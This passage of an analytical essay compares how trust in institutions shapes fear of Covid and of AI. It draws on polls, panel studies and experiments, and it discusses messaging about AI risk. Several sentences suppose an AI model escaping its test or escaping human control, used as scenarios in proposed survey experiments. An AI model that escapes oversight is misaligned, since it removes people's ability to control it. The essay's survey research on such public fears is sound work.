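The other person thinks the agency would have issued the same warning and the same approval whatever the facts, so both estimates stay at 10%. A pollster who compared the two people would find that the distrustful one fears the disease less and the vaccine more, although that person has simply ignored both messages. The distrustful person also has little reason to get vaccinated, because the vaccine seems as risky as the disease.

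As with AI, distrust could also increase fear of the danger, since someone who thinks officials are bungling testing and quarantine has good reason to expect to fall ill.

### Are distrustful people less afraid of Covid?

In South Korea, people who distrusted the government were more afraid of Covid. Lee, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *The association between the risk perceptions of COVID-19, trust in the government*, combined 23 telephone polls of 23,018 adults from February 2020 to February 2021. Among people who disapproved of President Moon Jae-in's performance, 78% worried about catching Covid and 58% expected to catch it, compared with 65% and 51% of those who approved. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for political ideology, age and other characteristics. But approval of a president is only a rough measure of trust. And when an outbreak followed large anti-government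 rallies, people who approved of Moon were more worried than at other times, perhaps because they could blame his opponents for the danger, as cultural theory would predict.

*Risk Perception towards COVID-19*, a research review, describes a ten-country study in which higher confidence in government was associated with lower perceived risk only in South Korea and Spain. The other eight countries showed no relationship, which could again be because two opposite effects cancelled out.

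*Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions* reports that Michael Siegrist and colleagues found signs of two opposing effects of trust in Switzerland. People with high general trust expected milder health consequences from Covid, while people with high "social trust", which in this study was close to trust in the government's response, expected worse ones. So people who distrusted those in charge were less afraid of the illness. The review reports the same pattern in both studies that measured the two kinds of trust.

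The Korean and Swiss results may differ because the researchers asked about different things. The chance of catching Covid depends partly on how well the government controls its spread, so people who distrust the government should rate that chance higher. Most people learn from health officials how ill the virus can make them, and those who distrust the officials may not believe what they say. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by asking both questions in the same country.

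In a study of parents, fear of Covid accounted for a little over a fifth of the link between trust in the authorities and attitudes to vaccination. *The association between populist-aligned views and engagement with public health interventions*, a review by Conway-Moore, Birch and colleagues (2026), includes it among 16 studies that interviewed people more than once. Parents who trusted the authorities saw more risk in Covid (a coefficient of 0.32), and those who saw more risk were more favourable to vaccinating their child (0.28). Multiplying the two gives an effect of about 0.09 through fear of the disease, compared with a direct effect of trust of 0.31. The direct effect presumably includes confidence in the vaccine itself. The model assumes that trust comes first, but a parent who was already frightened of Covid might have come to trust the officials who took it seriously.

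### Trust and vaccination across countries

For its 2018 Global Monitor, the British medical charity Wellcome surveyed people in more than 140 countries about science and vaccines. *Why did people refuse vaccination during the pandemic?* mentions one interpretation of the results, that people may come to accept the benefits of vaccination together where their society broadly agrees about science. If so, a distrustful person's opinion of vaccines depends partly on whether their neighbours are also distrustful. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* also links high public trust in science to higher confidence in vaccines.

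*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of how countries fared during the pandemic. It estimated infections in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusted them for factors such as income and altitude, and looked for what might explain the remaining differences. Official pandemic preparedness scores explained almost none of them. Trust in government accounted for 7.4% of the variation in infections, and trust in other people for 16.5%. In middle- and high-income countries, where vaccines were easier to get, both kinds of trust were also associated with higher vaccination rates.

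If these links were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government might have prevented 13% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in other people might have prevented 40%. But it is far from certain that they were causal. Bollyky and colleagues took their trust data from surveys between 2017 and 2021, so some respondents had already seen how their government handled the pandemic. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more inequality and corruption, either of which could help a virus spread. Better record-keeping in trusting countries is a less serious problem, because it would make their infection rates look higher and hide some of the benefit of trust.

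Trusting societies may have had fewer infections because people followed the rules, whether or not the virus frightened them, so low infection rates do not show that trusting people were more afraid. *Perceived COVID-19 risk is attenuated by ingroup trust* (Cruwys, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) used an experiment and two surveys that followed people over time, and found that people see less danger of infection from members of a group they trust, such as their neighbours.

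### Following the same people over time

Surveys that measure trust before people decide about a vaccine at least show which came first. Conway-Moore and colleagues concluded from 16 studies that distrust of elites and institutions tended to precede lower acceptance of vaccines and other precautions. Eleven of the studies used convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit), so the effect sizes may not apply to whole populations.

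One of these studies followed several hundred Americans from March 2020, when Trump was president and often played the virus down. After allowing for age, income, education and other characteristics, those who had trusted the CDC (the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal agency that recommends vaccines) had 2.7 times the odds of being vaccinated 20 months later as those who had not. Those who had trusted the White House had about a quarter of the odds of those who had not. The researchers did not control for political party, and party probably explains much of the second result. Even so, it makes no sense to credit these vaccinations to "trust in government", because different parts of the government were telling people different things.

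A British study in the review also found that it mattered which institution people distrusted. People with little confidence in the health service had 7.5 times the odds of refusing a Covid vaccine, but low confidence in the central government had no clear effect. The study had only 633 participants, so neither estimate is precise. Still, people do seem to judge the two separately. *Influence of COVID-19 on trust in routine immunization, health information sources* describes a 2023 survey in 23 countries in which 65% trusted the health authorities that recommended vaccination and 56% trusted their government's management of the pandemic.

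Other results are weaker. A study of 6,379 people in nine countries found that trust in scientists predicted whether people intended to get vaccinated about four times as strongly as it predicted whether they had done so by July 2021. In the five EU countries, the link between trust and actual vaccination was too small to distinguish from zero. Travel rules or pressure from employers may have persuaded some people to get vaccinated even though they still distrusted scientists. A Polish study interviewed people four times in 2020 and compared each person with their own usual attitudes, which removes any lasting difference between trusting and distrustful people. An increase in a person's belief in government conspiracies had no detectable effect on the precautions they took.

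Experiments could settle more about causes, but they may not confirm that a strong correlation is causal. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that people who thought scientists agreed about vaccination were more supportive of it, especially if they trusted scientists. Its experimental test found no evidence that perceiving this agreement caused the support.

### How Americans divided over the CDC

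Drew Altman, president of the health research organisation KFF, recalled in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Poll Finds Public Trust in CDC At Its Lowest Point* (2026) that 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans had trusted the CDC at the start of the pandemic. By 2023, KFF found that 40% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats trusted it for information about vaccines. In between, Republican politicians attacked the agency over masks, school closures and vaccine mandates.

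In January, KFF (2026) asked whether particular vaccines were safe for children. 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident that the Covid vaccine was safe, although Trump's first administration had paid for much of its development. For hepatitis B, the figures were 85% and 61%. For polio and for measles, mumps and rubella, at least 80% in both parties were confident. Many Republicans who no longer trusted the CDC therefore still trusted vaccines it had recommended for decades. Distrust seems to have mainly affected their view of a new product, which few people could judge from experience.

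Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had criticised vaccines for years, became health secretary in February 2025 and replaced much of the CDC's leadership. The government began cutting its list of routine childhood vaccinations in October, and by January 2026 the list covered 11 diseases instead of 17. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) charts Gallup's polls on the share of people who thought the CDC was doing an excellent or good job. The Republican figure for 2025 comes from Axios' *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr* (2025).

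| Year | President | All adults (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Trump | 64 | 70 | – |
| 2021 | Biden | 40 | 16 | – |
| 2024 | Biden | 40 | 19 | 65 |
| 2025 | Trump | 31 | 29 | 34 |
| 2026 | Trump | 26 | 32 | 20 |

### Conduct, or the party in power?

Party loyalty affects how people rate federal agencies. Democrats rated the CDC 46 points higher than Republicans did in 2024 and 12 points lower two years later. Opinions of most other federal agencies switched too, which Government Executive's *Which agencies do Americans think are doing a good job?* (2025) calls typical when the White House changes party.

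But Trump was also president in 2019. That year, 64% of all adults and 70% of Republicans rated the CDC well, which implies that roughly 60% of everyone else did too, three times the share of Democrats who did in 2026. The share of Republicans who rated the agency well rose by only 13 points after their party regained power, and remained far below 70%. The overall share also fell while Barack Obama was president, from 60% in 2013 to 50% in 2014, as the CDC faced criticism over the first Ebola cases in the United States.

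The timing of the latest fall is less clear, because two pollsters disagree. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026) reports that 77% of Americans trusted the CDC's health recommendations in spring 2025 and 50% a year later. Democrats' trust was still 92% in spring 2025, months after Trump and Kennedy had taken office, and then fell to 34%. This suggests that Democrats reacted to what the agency did. In KFF's polls, however, Democrats' trust in the CDC for vaccine information had already dropped to 64% by September 2025, before the government cut the list of recommended childhood vaccines, and fell only 9 more points by January.

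The polls also differ on which party now trusts the CDC more. In KFF's January poll, 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans trusted the agency, while in Harvard's spring poll, 34% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans did. KFF asked specifically about vaccines, which may have reminded Republicans of their disagreements with the CDC.

Kennedy predicted that the shorter list would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard about it, KFF found that 53% trusted federal health agencies less as a result and 14% trusted them more. Eighty percent of the Democrats in this group trusted the agencies less, but about half of the Republicans said it made no difference. The agencies' conduct evidently mattered, but people judged the same decision differently according to their party. The decision also affected state health departments, which had not made it. Harvard found that trust in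 them fell from 80% to 66% in the same year.

Opinions of vaccines changed much less than opinions of the CDC. Between 2022 and 2025, trust in the agency stayed at about 75% in Harvard's polls, while the share of Americans who called childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 70% to 63%. The following year, trust fell by 27 points but the "very safe" share fell by only 6, to 57%. That is still above the 54% of 2019, which weakens Woods's use of vaccines as an example of a technology that has lost public confidence.

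Only a third of Democrats trusted the CDC in spring 2026, but 96% thought childhood vaccines were very or somewhat safe. The agency had become more doubtful about vaccines, and Democrats kept their earlier opinion because they had stopped believing it. Republicans who distrusted the CDC in 2021 had rejected its advice in favor of vaccines. In both cases distrust made people discount what the agency said, and whether that left them more or less afraid depended on the message.

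Confidence in childhood vaccines may not last. KFF reported in October 2026 that people in both parties still had high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines, but about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier. According to KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026), childhood vaccination rates are declining and measles has made a major return. These polls asked mostly about vaccines, so they do not show whether parents have also become less afraid of measles.

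### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies, like health agencies, both warn the public about a danger and assure it about a product. Pollsters can separate people's reactions to these messages for vaccines by asking about the disease and the injection separately, but with AI the danger and the product are the same thing, so a single answer reflects both reactions.

Regulation is a closer equivalent of the vaccine, since many of the people warning about AI recommend it as the remedy. Sacks and others on the right treat it as the real purpose of the alarm, much as some Republicans treated the Covid vaccine. The CDC's recent history also suggests that their supporters might react differently to warnings from officials they had chosen. People who had already taken a public position would find it harder to change, and no administration has yet provided a clear test of this.

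Believing a warning about AI requires much less of people than believing one about Covid did. In 2021, someone who accepted that Covid was dangerous had to decide whether to get vaccinated, and a person who dreaded the vaccine had a motive to think the disease was mild. Nobody has to take a medical risk because AI might be dangerous. Americans therefore have less reason to play down the danger, and distrust may reduce fear of AI less than it reduced fear of Covid. On the other hand, if Kahan is right, people are freer to follow their group when a mistaken opinion does them no harm.

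Experts also disagree much more about AI than about vaccines. Specialists overwhelmingly agree that the standard childhood vaccines are safe and that measles is dangerous, so when a distrustful parent thinks otherwise, researchers can reasonably treat the distrust as part of why the parent is mistaken. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from almost nothing to very high. Someone who dismisses a warning from OpenAI may distrust the company, but may also have listened to a well-qualified scientist who thinks the danger is small.

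## What surveys and experiments on AI show about trust and fear

Few researchers have measured both fear of AI and trust in the institutions behind it in the same people. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues did so in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), using an online survey of 1,099 American adults conducted between May and July 2023. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, education, income, race and region.

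Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that AI was likely to harm them personally, other Americans and future generations, and to cause human extinction. Their perceived risk was the average of these four ratings. The survey also measured trust in AI companies, governments and the technology itself.

| Trust in | Correlation with perceived risk | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
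| AI companies (three questions) | −0.39 | 15 |
| Governments (one question) | −0.31 | 10 |
| Governments (index of three questions) | −0.12 | 1 |
| AI technologies such as chatbots and robots (four questions) | −0.43 | 18 |

People who trusted more saw less risk on every measure. Trust in companies explains more of the variance in perceived risk than the 10% that Sjöberg considers typical for other hazards, and noise in the answers probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Correcting for this noise with the survey's reliability estimates (0.76 for company trust and 0.88 for perceived risk) gives a correlation of about −0.48, or 23% of the variance.

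Trust in companies seems to matter more than trust in governments. The two are strongly correlated (0.68, with trust in governments measured by a single question), and adding trust in governments to trust in companies raises the variance explained only from 15.2% to about 15.6%.

The two extra questions in the government index asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The published figures imply that answers to these two questions together had almost exactly zero correlation with perceived risk. Believing that a government could control AI evidently does not reassure people much, perhaps because they doubt that it will.

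### Do the questions measure trust and fear of catastrophe?

Extinction makes up only a quarter of the risk score, so someone who gave it the lowest rating and the other three harms the highest would score 5.5, well above the average of 4.56. Respondents were less convinced about extinction (3.86 on average) than about harm to future generations (5.07).

People tended to answer the survey's four questions alike. The combined score's reliability of 0.88 implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between any two questions, so answers about extinction probably relate to trust in much the same way as the whole score does. Bullock and colleagues used public data, so anyone can check whether this is true.

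The measure of company trust has a worse problem, because one of its three questions was whether the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions of it. Someone who thinks that no company, however honest, could control a superhuman AI has to answer no, which counts as distrust. Part of the −0.39 is therefore a correlation between one belief about risk and another. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' scale of techno-scepticism had a similar flaw.

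The single question about governments doesn't have this problem, but its wording is odd. Respondents were told that AI systems include many different parts, and were asked how much they trusted several of these, including companies and governments. Someone who dislikes AI might give a low rating to anything presented as part of it, which could help explain why trust in companies and trust in governments were so closely related.

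That possibility resembles the rival model from the research on GM food, in which an overall attitude shapes both trust and fear. Trust in AI technologies can stand in for that attitude. Among people with the same trust in the technology, the correlation between company trust and perceived risk weakens from −0.39 to about −0.15. The rival model predicts such a drop, but trust in chatbots, like acceptance of GM food, overlaps with the fear researchers are trying to explain.

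### Two kinds of trust, two opposite effects on policy

Bullock and colleagues also asked people about their support for slowing AI development and banning parts of it, including AI smarter than humans and data centers large enough to train it. The table shows how many standard deviations support rises or falls when each measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The estimates also control for age, income, political orientation and other characteristics.

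| Predictor | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, allowing for perceived risk | Bans | Bans, allowing for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments (index) | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |
| Variance explained by everything | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

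People who trust governments more tend to support restrictions on AI more, while those who trust companies more tend to support them less. This makes sense if people's support depends on whether they think the companies need supervision and whether they think a government could provide it.

Before any adjustment, Americans who said they trusted the government on the single question tended to be less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28). The index had a correlation close to zero. The effect becomes positive only when we compare people who trust companies and AI equally. Of two people who both distrust OpenAI, the one who trusts the government more is more likely to want a slowdown. But most people who trust the government also trust the companies, and see less need for a slowdown.

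Controlling for perceived risk halves the effect of trust in companies on support for slowing AI and removes its effect on support for bans. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mainly because it affects how much risk people see. But the results would look the same if fear came first and led people both to lose trust in the companies and to demand a ban.

Political orientation provides a small test of whether trust explains people's fears. In 2023, conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals did (a coefficient of 0.11). Controlling for all three kinds of trust only reduced this difference to 0.10, but controlling for perceived risk as well reduced it to 0.04, which could be due to chance. Conservatives apparently wanted bans because they saw more danger in AI, and their level of trust does not explain why they did.

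### When Republicans and Democrats traded places

The change of president in January 2025 offers a natural experiment because it shifted trust in government without any researcher arranging it. Republicans became more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, and Democrats became less confident. If distrust causes fear, Republicans should have become less worried about AI and Democrats more worried.

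Gottfried and colleagues report how confident each party was in August 2024 and February 2026. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports how worried each party was. Both studies count independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

| Share of each party (%) | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, 2024 | 70 | 54 |
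| The same, 2026 | 61 | 74 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, 2024 | 60 | 59 |
| The same, 2026 | 53 | 65 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 2023 | 59 | 46 |
| The same, June 2025 | 50 | 51 |

Concern moved in the predicted direction in both parties. The dates do not match exactly, but Republicans had already become the more confident party by the time of the last row. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats.

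A general loss of trust cannot explain what happened among Democrats, because they trusted the European Union more than the US government to regulate AI. Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Democrats trusted the EU to do so, compared with 33% of Republicans.

The sizes of the changes are harder to explain. Republicans went from 16 points more distrustful of government than Democrats to 13 points less distrustful, a swing of 29 points. They also went from 13 points more concerned to 1 point less concerned, a swing of 14. If lost confidence in government were the only cause, it would have to make a person about 48 percentage points more likely to be mainly concerned (14 ÷ 29). Bullock and colleagues' correlation of −0.31 for trust in governments suggests a gap nearer 30 points. That would account for about 9 of the 14 points, and only if the whole correlation were causal.

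The parties probably also moved because the change of president changed what party leaders said about AI. In its article on the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of companies' reputations, *The Washington Times* (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats held roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024 and then moved far apart. It also notes that the new administration favored AI development and deregulation. A Republican who heard Trump praise AI might have come to like the technology, the companies and the government's handling of both, without one opinion causing another.

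Distrust of the government is also a poor explanation for the largest rise in concern. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while a Democrat was president. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned in 2021, according to Tech Brew (2025), so their concern must have risen by a similar amount. Both parties became more worried around the time ChatGPT appeared, though confidence in the government may help explain which party worries more.

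The national share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that it was 52% in both 2023 and June 2026. Changes by age were even larger than changes by party. Over the same period, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. A change of president does not obviously explain why these groups moved in opposite directions.

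### Party differences depend on the question

The parties differ more about what the government should do than about what AI will do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, conducted in February–March and June–July.

| Share who said so (%) | Republicans, winter | Republicans, summer | Democrats, winter | Democrats, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
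| AI will have a negative impact on the US over the next 10 years | 38 | 36 | 45 | 41 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 53 | 58 | 77 | 80 |

Democrats were only 5 to 7 points more likely to expect harm, but 22 to 24 points more likely to think the government had done too little. If distrust of the government led directly to fear of AI, the gap in expected harm would probably be wider. People may judge the government's record along party lines but judge AI on other grounds.

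In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Because so many people in every group chose those answers, the survey could have missed a real difference in how afraid they were. Questions about whether people like AI can split respondents much more evenly, which makes differences between groups easier to see. Fox News found that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favorably, compared with 43% of voters overall.

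In ABC News's October 2026 poll, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction from AI. Clearer Thinking had found no such difference on superintelligence a year earlier, many months after the parties had traded places on trust in the government. If distrust alone had produced the gap, the gap should have been visible by then. Trump's "hoax" posts came between the two surveys, so what politicians said about the danger may have mattered more. But the surveys used different questions, and Clearer Thinking's sample was small.

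Distrust of Trump's handling of AI now extends well beyond Democrats. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Their disapproval may be a result of fearing AI as well as a cause of that fear.

### Can reading about AI reduce trust?

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analyzed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and took less part in political discussion and decisions about technology. Both differences remained after the researchers allowed for respondents' politics, background and views on technology.

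The researchers then ran the same experiment on nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. They chose at random whether each participant read that AI would replace human labor or that it would create new jobs. In both countries, those who read about replacement expressed less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to engage politically with AI.

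Participants read a randomly assigned story, so existing distrust cannot explain the difference. A belief about what AI will do can evidently lower trust in institutions, even those that did not build it.

The experiments leave the size and duration of the effect uncertain. With about 600 people reading each story, a difference of little more than a tenth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant, so a significant effect could still be small. Because the experiments compared a gloomy story with a hopeful one, an unknown share of the difference may have come from the hopeful story raising trust. The results also may not apply to human extinction, which is a much less familiar prospect than losing one's job. Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone might lose faith in a government that allows it, or might turn to the government as the only body strong enough to prevent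 it.

Granulo and colleagues did not test why the story about jobs lowered trust. Raff told the University of Vienna that AI could change the whole economic and social system, so people who expect it to replace workers may lose confidence in the political system. Alternatively, participants may have blamed politicians for failing to protect jobs. Asking them who was responsible would help distinguish these explanations.

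A larger experiment suggests that pessimistic predictions also make people want the government to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and others read none. The pessimistic statement made people 6.7 percentage points more likely to want politicians to intervene, while the optimistic one made them 2.6 points less likely. If pessimism about jobs also lowers trust in government, such predictions could make people want more intervention from a government they trust less, which is roughly the position of many Americans.

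The two experiments appear to disagree about political engagement. Granulo and colleagues found that people who read the gloomy story were less willing to engage. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, people who read an optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. These results may be compatible, because signing a petition takes a minute and people may do it without expecting to influence the future of AI. Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did.

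Job worries do not explain all the recent changes in concern about AI. McClain and Park found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and their general concern rose too. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, but general concern fell by 9 points.

### Why comparisons between countries can mislead

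Woods compared only five countries, using trust figures from the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer. With so few, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.88 to pass the usual test for statistical significance, and a writer who chooses the countries can easily find five that fit the argument.

*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries, where a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was around half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Australians usually express more trust in their government than Greeks do, yet the two countries were about equally concerned. In 15 of the 25 countries, the largest group was equally concerned and excited, so calling a whole country fearful or hopeful overlooks the mixed feelings of many of its people.

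Even a strong correlation between countries would not show that distrustful people are more afraid. Here is an invented example:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who trust the government (%) | 70 | 40 |
| Share afraid of AI among those who trust it (%) | 35 | 55 |
| Share afraid of AI among those who do not (%) | 35 | 55 |

Country B has less trust and more fear, but within each country, trusting and distrustful people are equally afraid. Something other than distrust must make people in Country B more fearful, such as more workers having office jobs that AI could do. Someone who saw only the national averages could wrongly conclude that distrust causes fear.

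Within the population, people who are pessimistic about AI are less satisfied with democracy, but a comparison of national averages could show the opposite. Granulo told the University of Vienna that the belief that AI replaces workers is particularly common in economically developed countries, and in Europe, people in richer countries also tend to be more satisfied with democracy.

Trust in one's own government may also be the wrong thing to compare. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so a Nigerian who trusts their government might still doubt that it could influence those companies. And in countries where criticizing the government is risky, people may tell a pollster that they trust it when they do not, which could partly explain some of the highest recorded levels of trust.

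### What a decisive study would measure

Interviewing the same people twice, as in the test described for GM food, would help show whether distrust or fear comes first, but a third interview would reveal more. Researchers could then see whether people who lose trust later become more afraid, whether people who become more afraid later lose trust, or both.

Such a study is feasible. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, or 93% of those who took part in the winter. It did not ask how much they trusted AI companies, but adding a few questions would not be difficult. Their answers about AI's expected impact correlated at 0.64 between the two interviews, so opinions are stable enough to measure but still change somewhat.

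Much of the apparent change would be noise, however. Suppose 80% of the variation in each interview's answers reflects real differences between people. With a correlation of 0.64 between interviews, only about 44% of the variation in measured change would be real:

(0.80 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.44

If real changes in trust and fear had a correlation of −0.3, and the questions about trust were as noisy as those about fear, the measured correlation would be only about −0.13. A panel the size of Annenberg's would usually detect that, but a study of a few hundred people could easily miss it. Asking several questions about each opinion would reduce the noise.

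The questions would also have to avoid the overlaps in Bullock and colleagues' survey. Extinction, loss of control and misuse each need a separate question. The survey should ask about trust in companies, regulators and politicians separately, with different questions for each group's honesty and competence. None of the trust questions should ask whether AI is controllable. Researchers would need to measure general trust, worldviews and whether people believe the companies' warnings, since each might account for part of the relationship.

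Researchers could also combine the two experiments imagined earlier, one about inspectors and one about a new danger, in a single study that randomly assigns participants to one of four versions. The AI laboratory would either obey its inspectors or ignore them, and its model would either stay within its test or escape. All participants would answer the same questions about trust and fear immediately afterwards and again a month later. If ignoring the inspectors raised fear as much as the escape did, distrust would be a serious cause of fear. If the escape also lowered trust in the laboratory that obeyed its inspectors, fear of the technology would be damaging trust even in an institution that had behaved well.

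Participants would still be reacting to an imaginary laboratory, so researchers could check the results against a real change of government. They could interview people before and after the White House next changes party, asking about AI and about a danger that no president controls, such as a supervolcano eruption. If Democrats' and Republicans' fear of the volcano changed as much as their fear of AI, the cause would be their general mood. If only their fear of AI changed, trust in the new government would be a more likely cause, though researchers would still have to account for what each party's leaders were saying about AI at the time.

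## Who can warn the public about AI, and how

Helping the public judge AI risk accurately may require alarming some people and calming others. How to do this depends on what drives public fear. If people judge a danger by the institutions behind it, they probably judge a warning by who gives it, so the messenger matters most. If they judge a danger by their worldview, the same facts need a different framing for each group. If they respond to what they learn, a clear explanation should work whoever gives it.

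### Whom Americans say they trust

In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette asked Americans whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. University researchers and international bodies led the list, ahead of researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody. That share was 35% among people who had never used AI, 29% among conservatives and 30% among people very concerned about AI's long-term impact. Some of the most worried Americans would therefore be hard for any expert to reach.

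People who scored low on the survey's quiz about AI trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers. Chief executives' statements about the danger may therefore have the most influence on people who know little about AI.

Respondents mostly got their information about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators, so a professor's warning usually reaches them through someone else. Relying mainly on scientists to warn about AI could also divide the political parties over the warning. The University of Wisconsin–Madison found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself is not a polarized issue.

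### Changing only the messenger

People may say they trust professors and still pay little attention to who wrote the article in front of them. Researchers can test this by attributing the same information to different sources. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran such a test with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy, and others read that its electricity use rivals that of whole countries, with the information attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

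| Change compared with the control group (points) | From a journalist | From a scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive message | +20.7 | +20.4 |
| Negative message | −30.4 | −28.4 |

Switching from the negative message to the positive one changed the average answer by about 50 points, while switching the messenger changed it by at most about 2. Brodeur and colleagues measured many other opinions, and the messenger made a significant difference to only one, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. With so many comparisons, that could easily be chance. They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which the message's framing had a substantial effect and the messenger had none.

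These results favor the view that people respond to content. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists, and neither messenger had an obvious reason to mislead. If trust governs fear, reactions should differ only between messengers whom people trust to different degrees, so an AI company would have made a better comparison.

Few experiments vary the source of a warning about AI. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes one from April 2026, in which 635 Chinese adults saw an invented social media post about a risk of AI. The post was attributed to scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Participants had to look at it for 40 seconds, then reported how credible they found it and how much they feared AI. The raw data are public, so anyone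 can check whether the company's warning had less effect. But with about 106 people per source, a difference between two sources would be statistically significant only if it exceeded a quarter of a standard deviation. Results might also differ in the United States, where people are less positive about AI.

Other studies changed the messenger and the message together. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed 500 American and Dutch participants news articles and videos about extinction by AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, although there was no control group. One reader of the study credited the success of a CNN clip to Stephen Hawking's reputation, while another thought the writer James Barrat, who also appeared, was a very good speaker. *AI x-risk in the news*, a follow-up, suggests that reputable outlets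 raise concern more, because an item from The Economist had an especially large effect. But The Economist may just have published a better article. Similarly, the audience in Kestin and Soares's study heard arguments that AI could be catastrophic at an event that Harvard's Division of Science co-hosted, which may have made the arguments seem more respectable.

If distrust makes people dismiss warnings, people who distrust AI companies should be less swayed by a warning about losing control of AI when it is attributed to an AI company than when the same warning is attributed to a university researcher.

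### Why extinction came last in a message test

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings would make Americans take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages every time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups.

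Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything in their lives.

This method can only rank messages against one another. If all 18 made people want to act, one theme would still come last. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe increased concern, so warnings of extinction have some effect. People may also find a message compelling and do nothing about it, like most of those who told Battiston and colleagues they would sign a petition.

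The researchers designed the test for campaigning, and they say so. They hope worry about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. This may be good strategy, but it does not help people judge how likely a catastrophe is. A parent who reads about a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot learns something important about chatbots, but nothing about whether AI agents can escape human control. The parent might then demand age limits, which would not prevent an escape. If campaigners talk about children while worrying mainly about extinction, their opponents can accuse them of using children as cover. Campaigners could avoid this by saying openly that they worry about both.

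The test weakly supports the view that worldview matters. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, as one would expect if hierarchists worry most about threats to order. But weapons and job losses are different dangers, and a proper test would frame the same danger in different ways, for example by blaming an escaped AI system on either a reckless corporation or a hostile foreign state. Even if the framings worked, telling each group only the version it likes would be persuasion, whereas informing people would require mentioning both possibilities to everyone.

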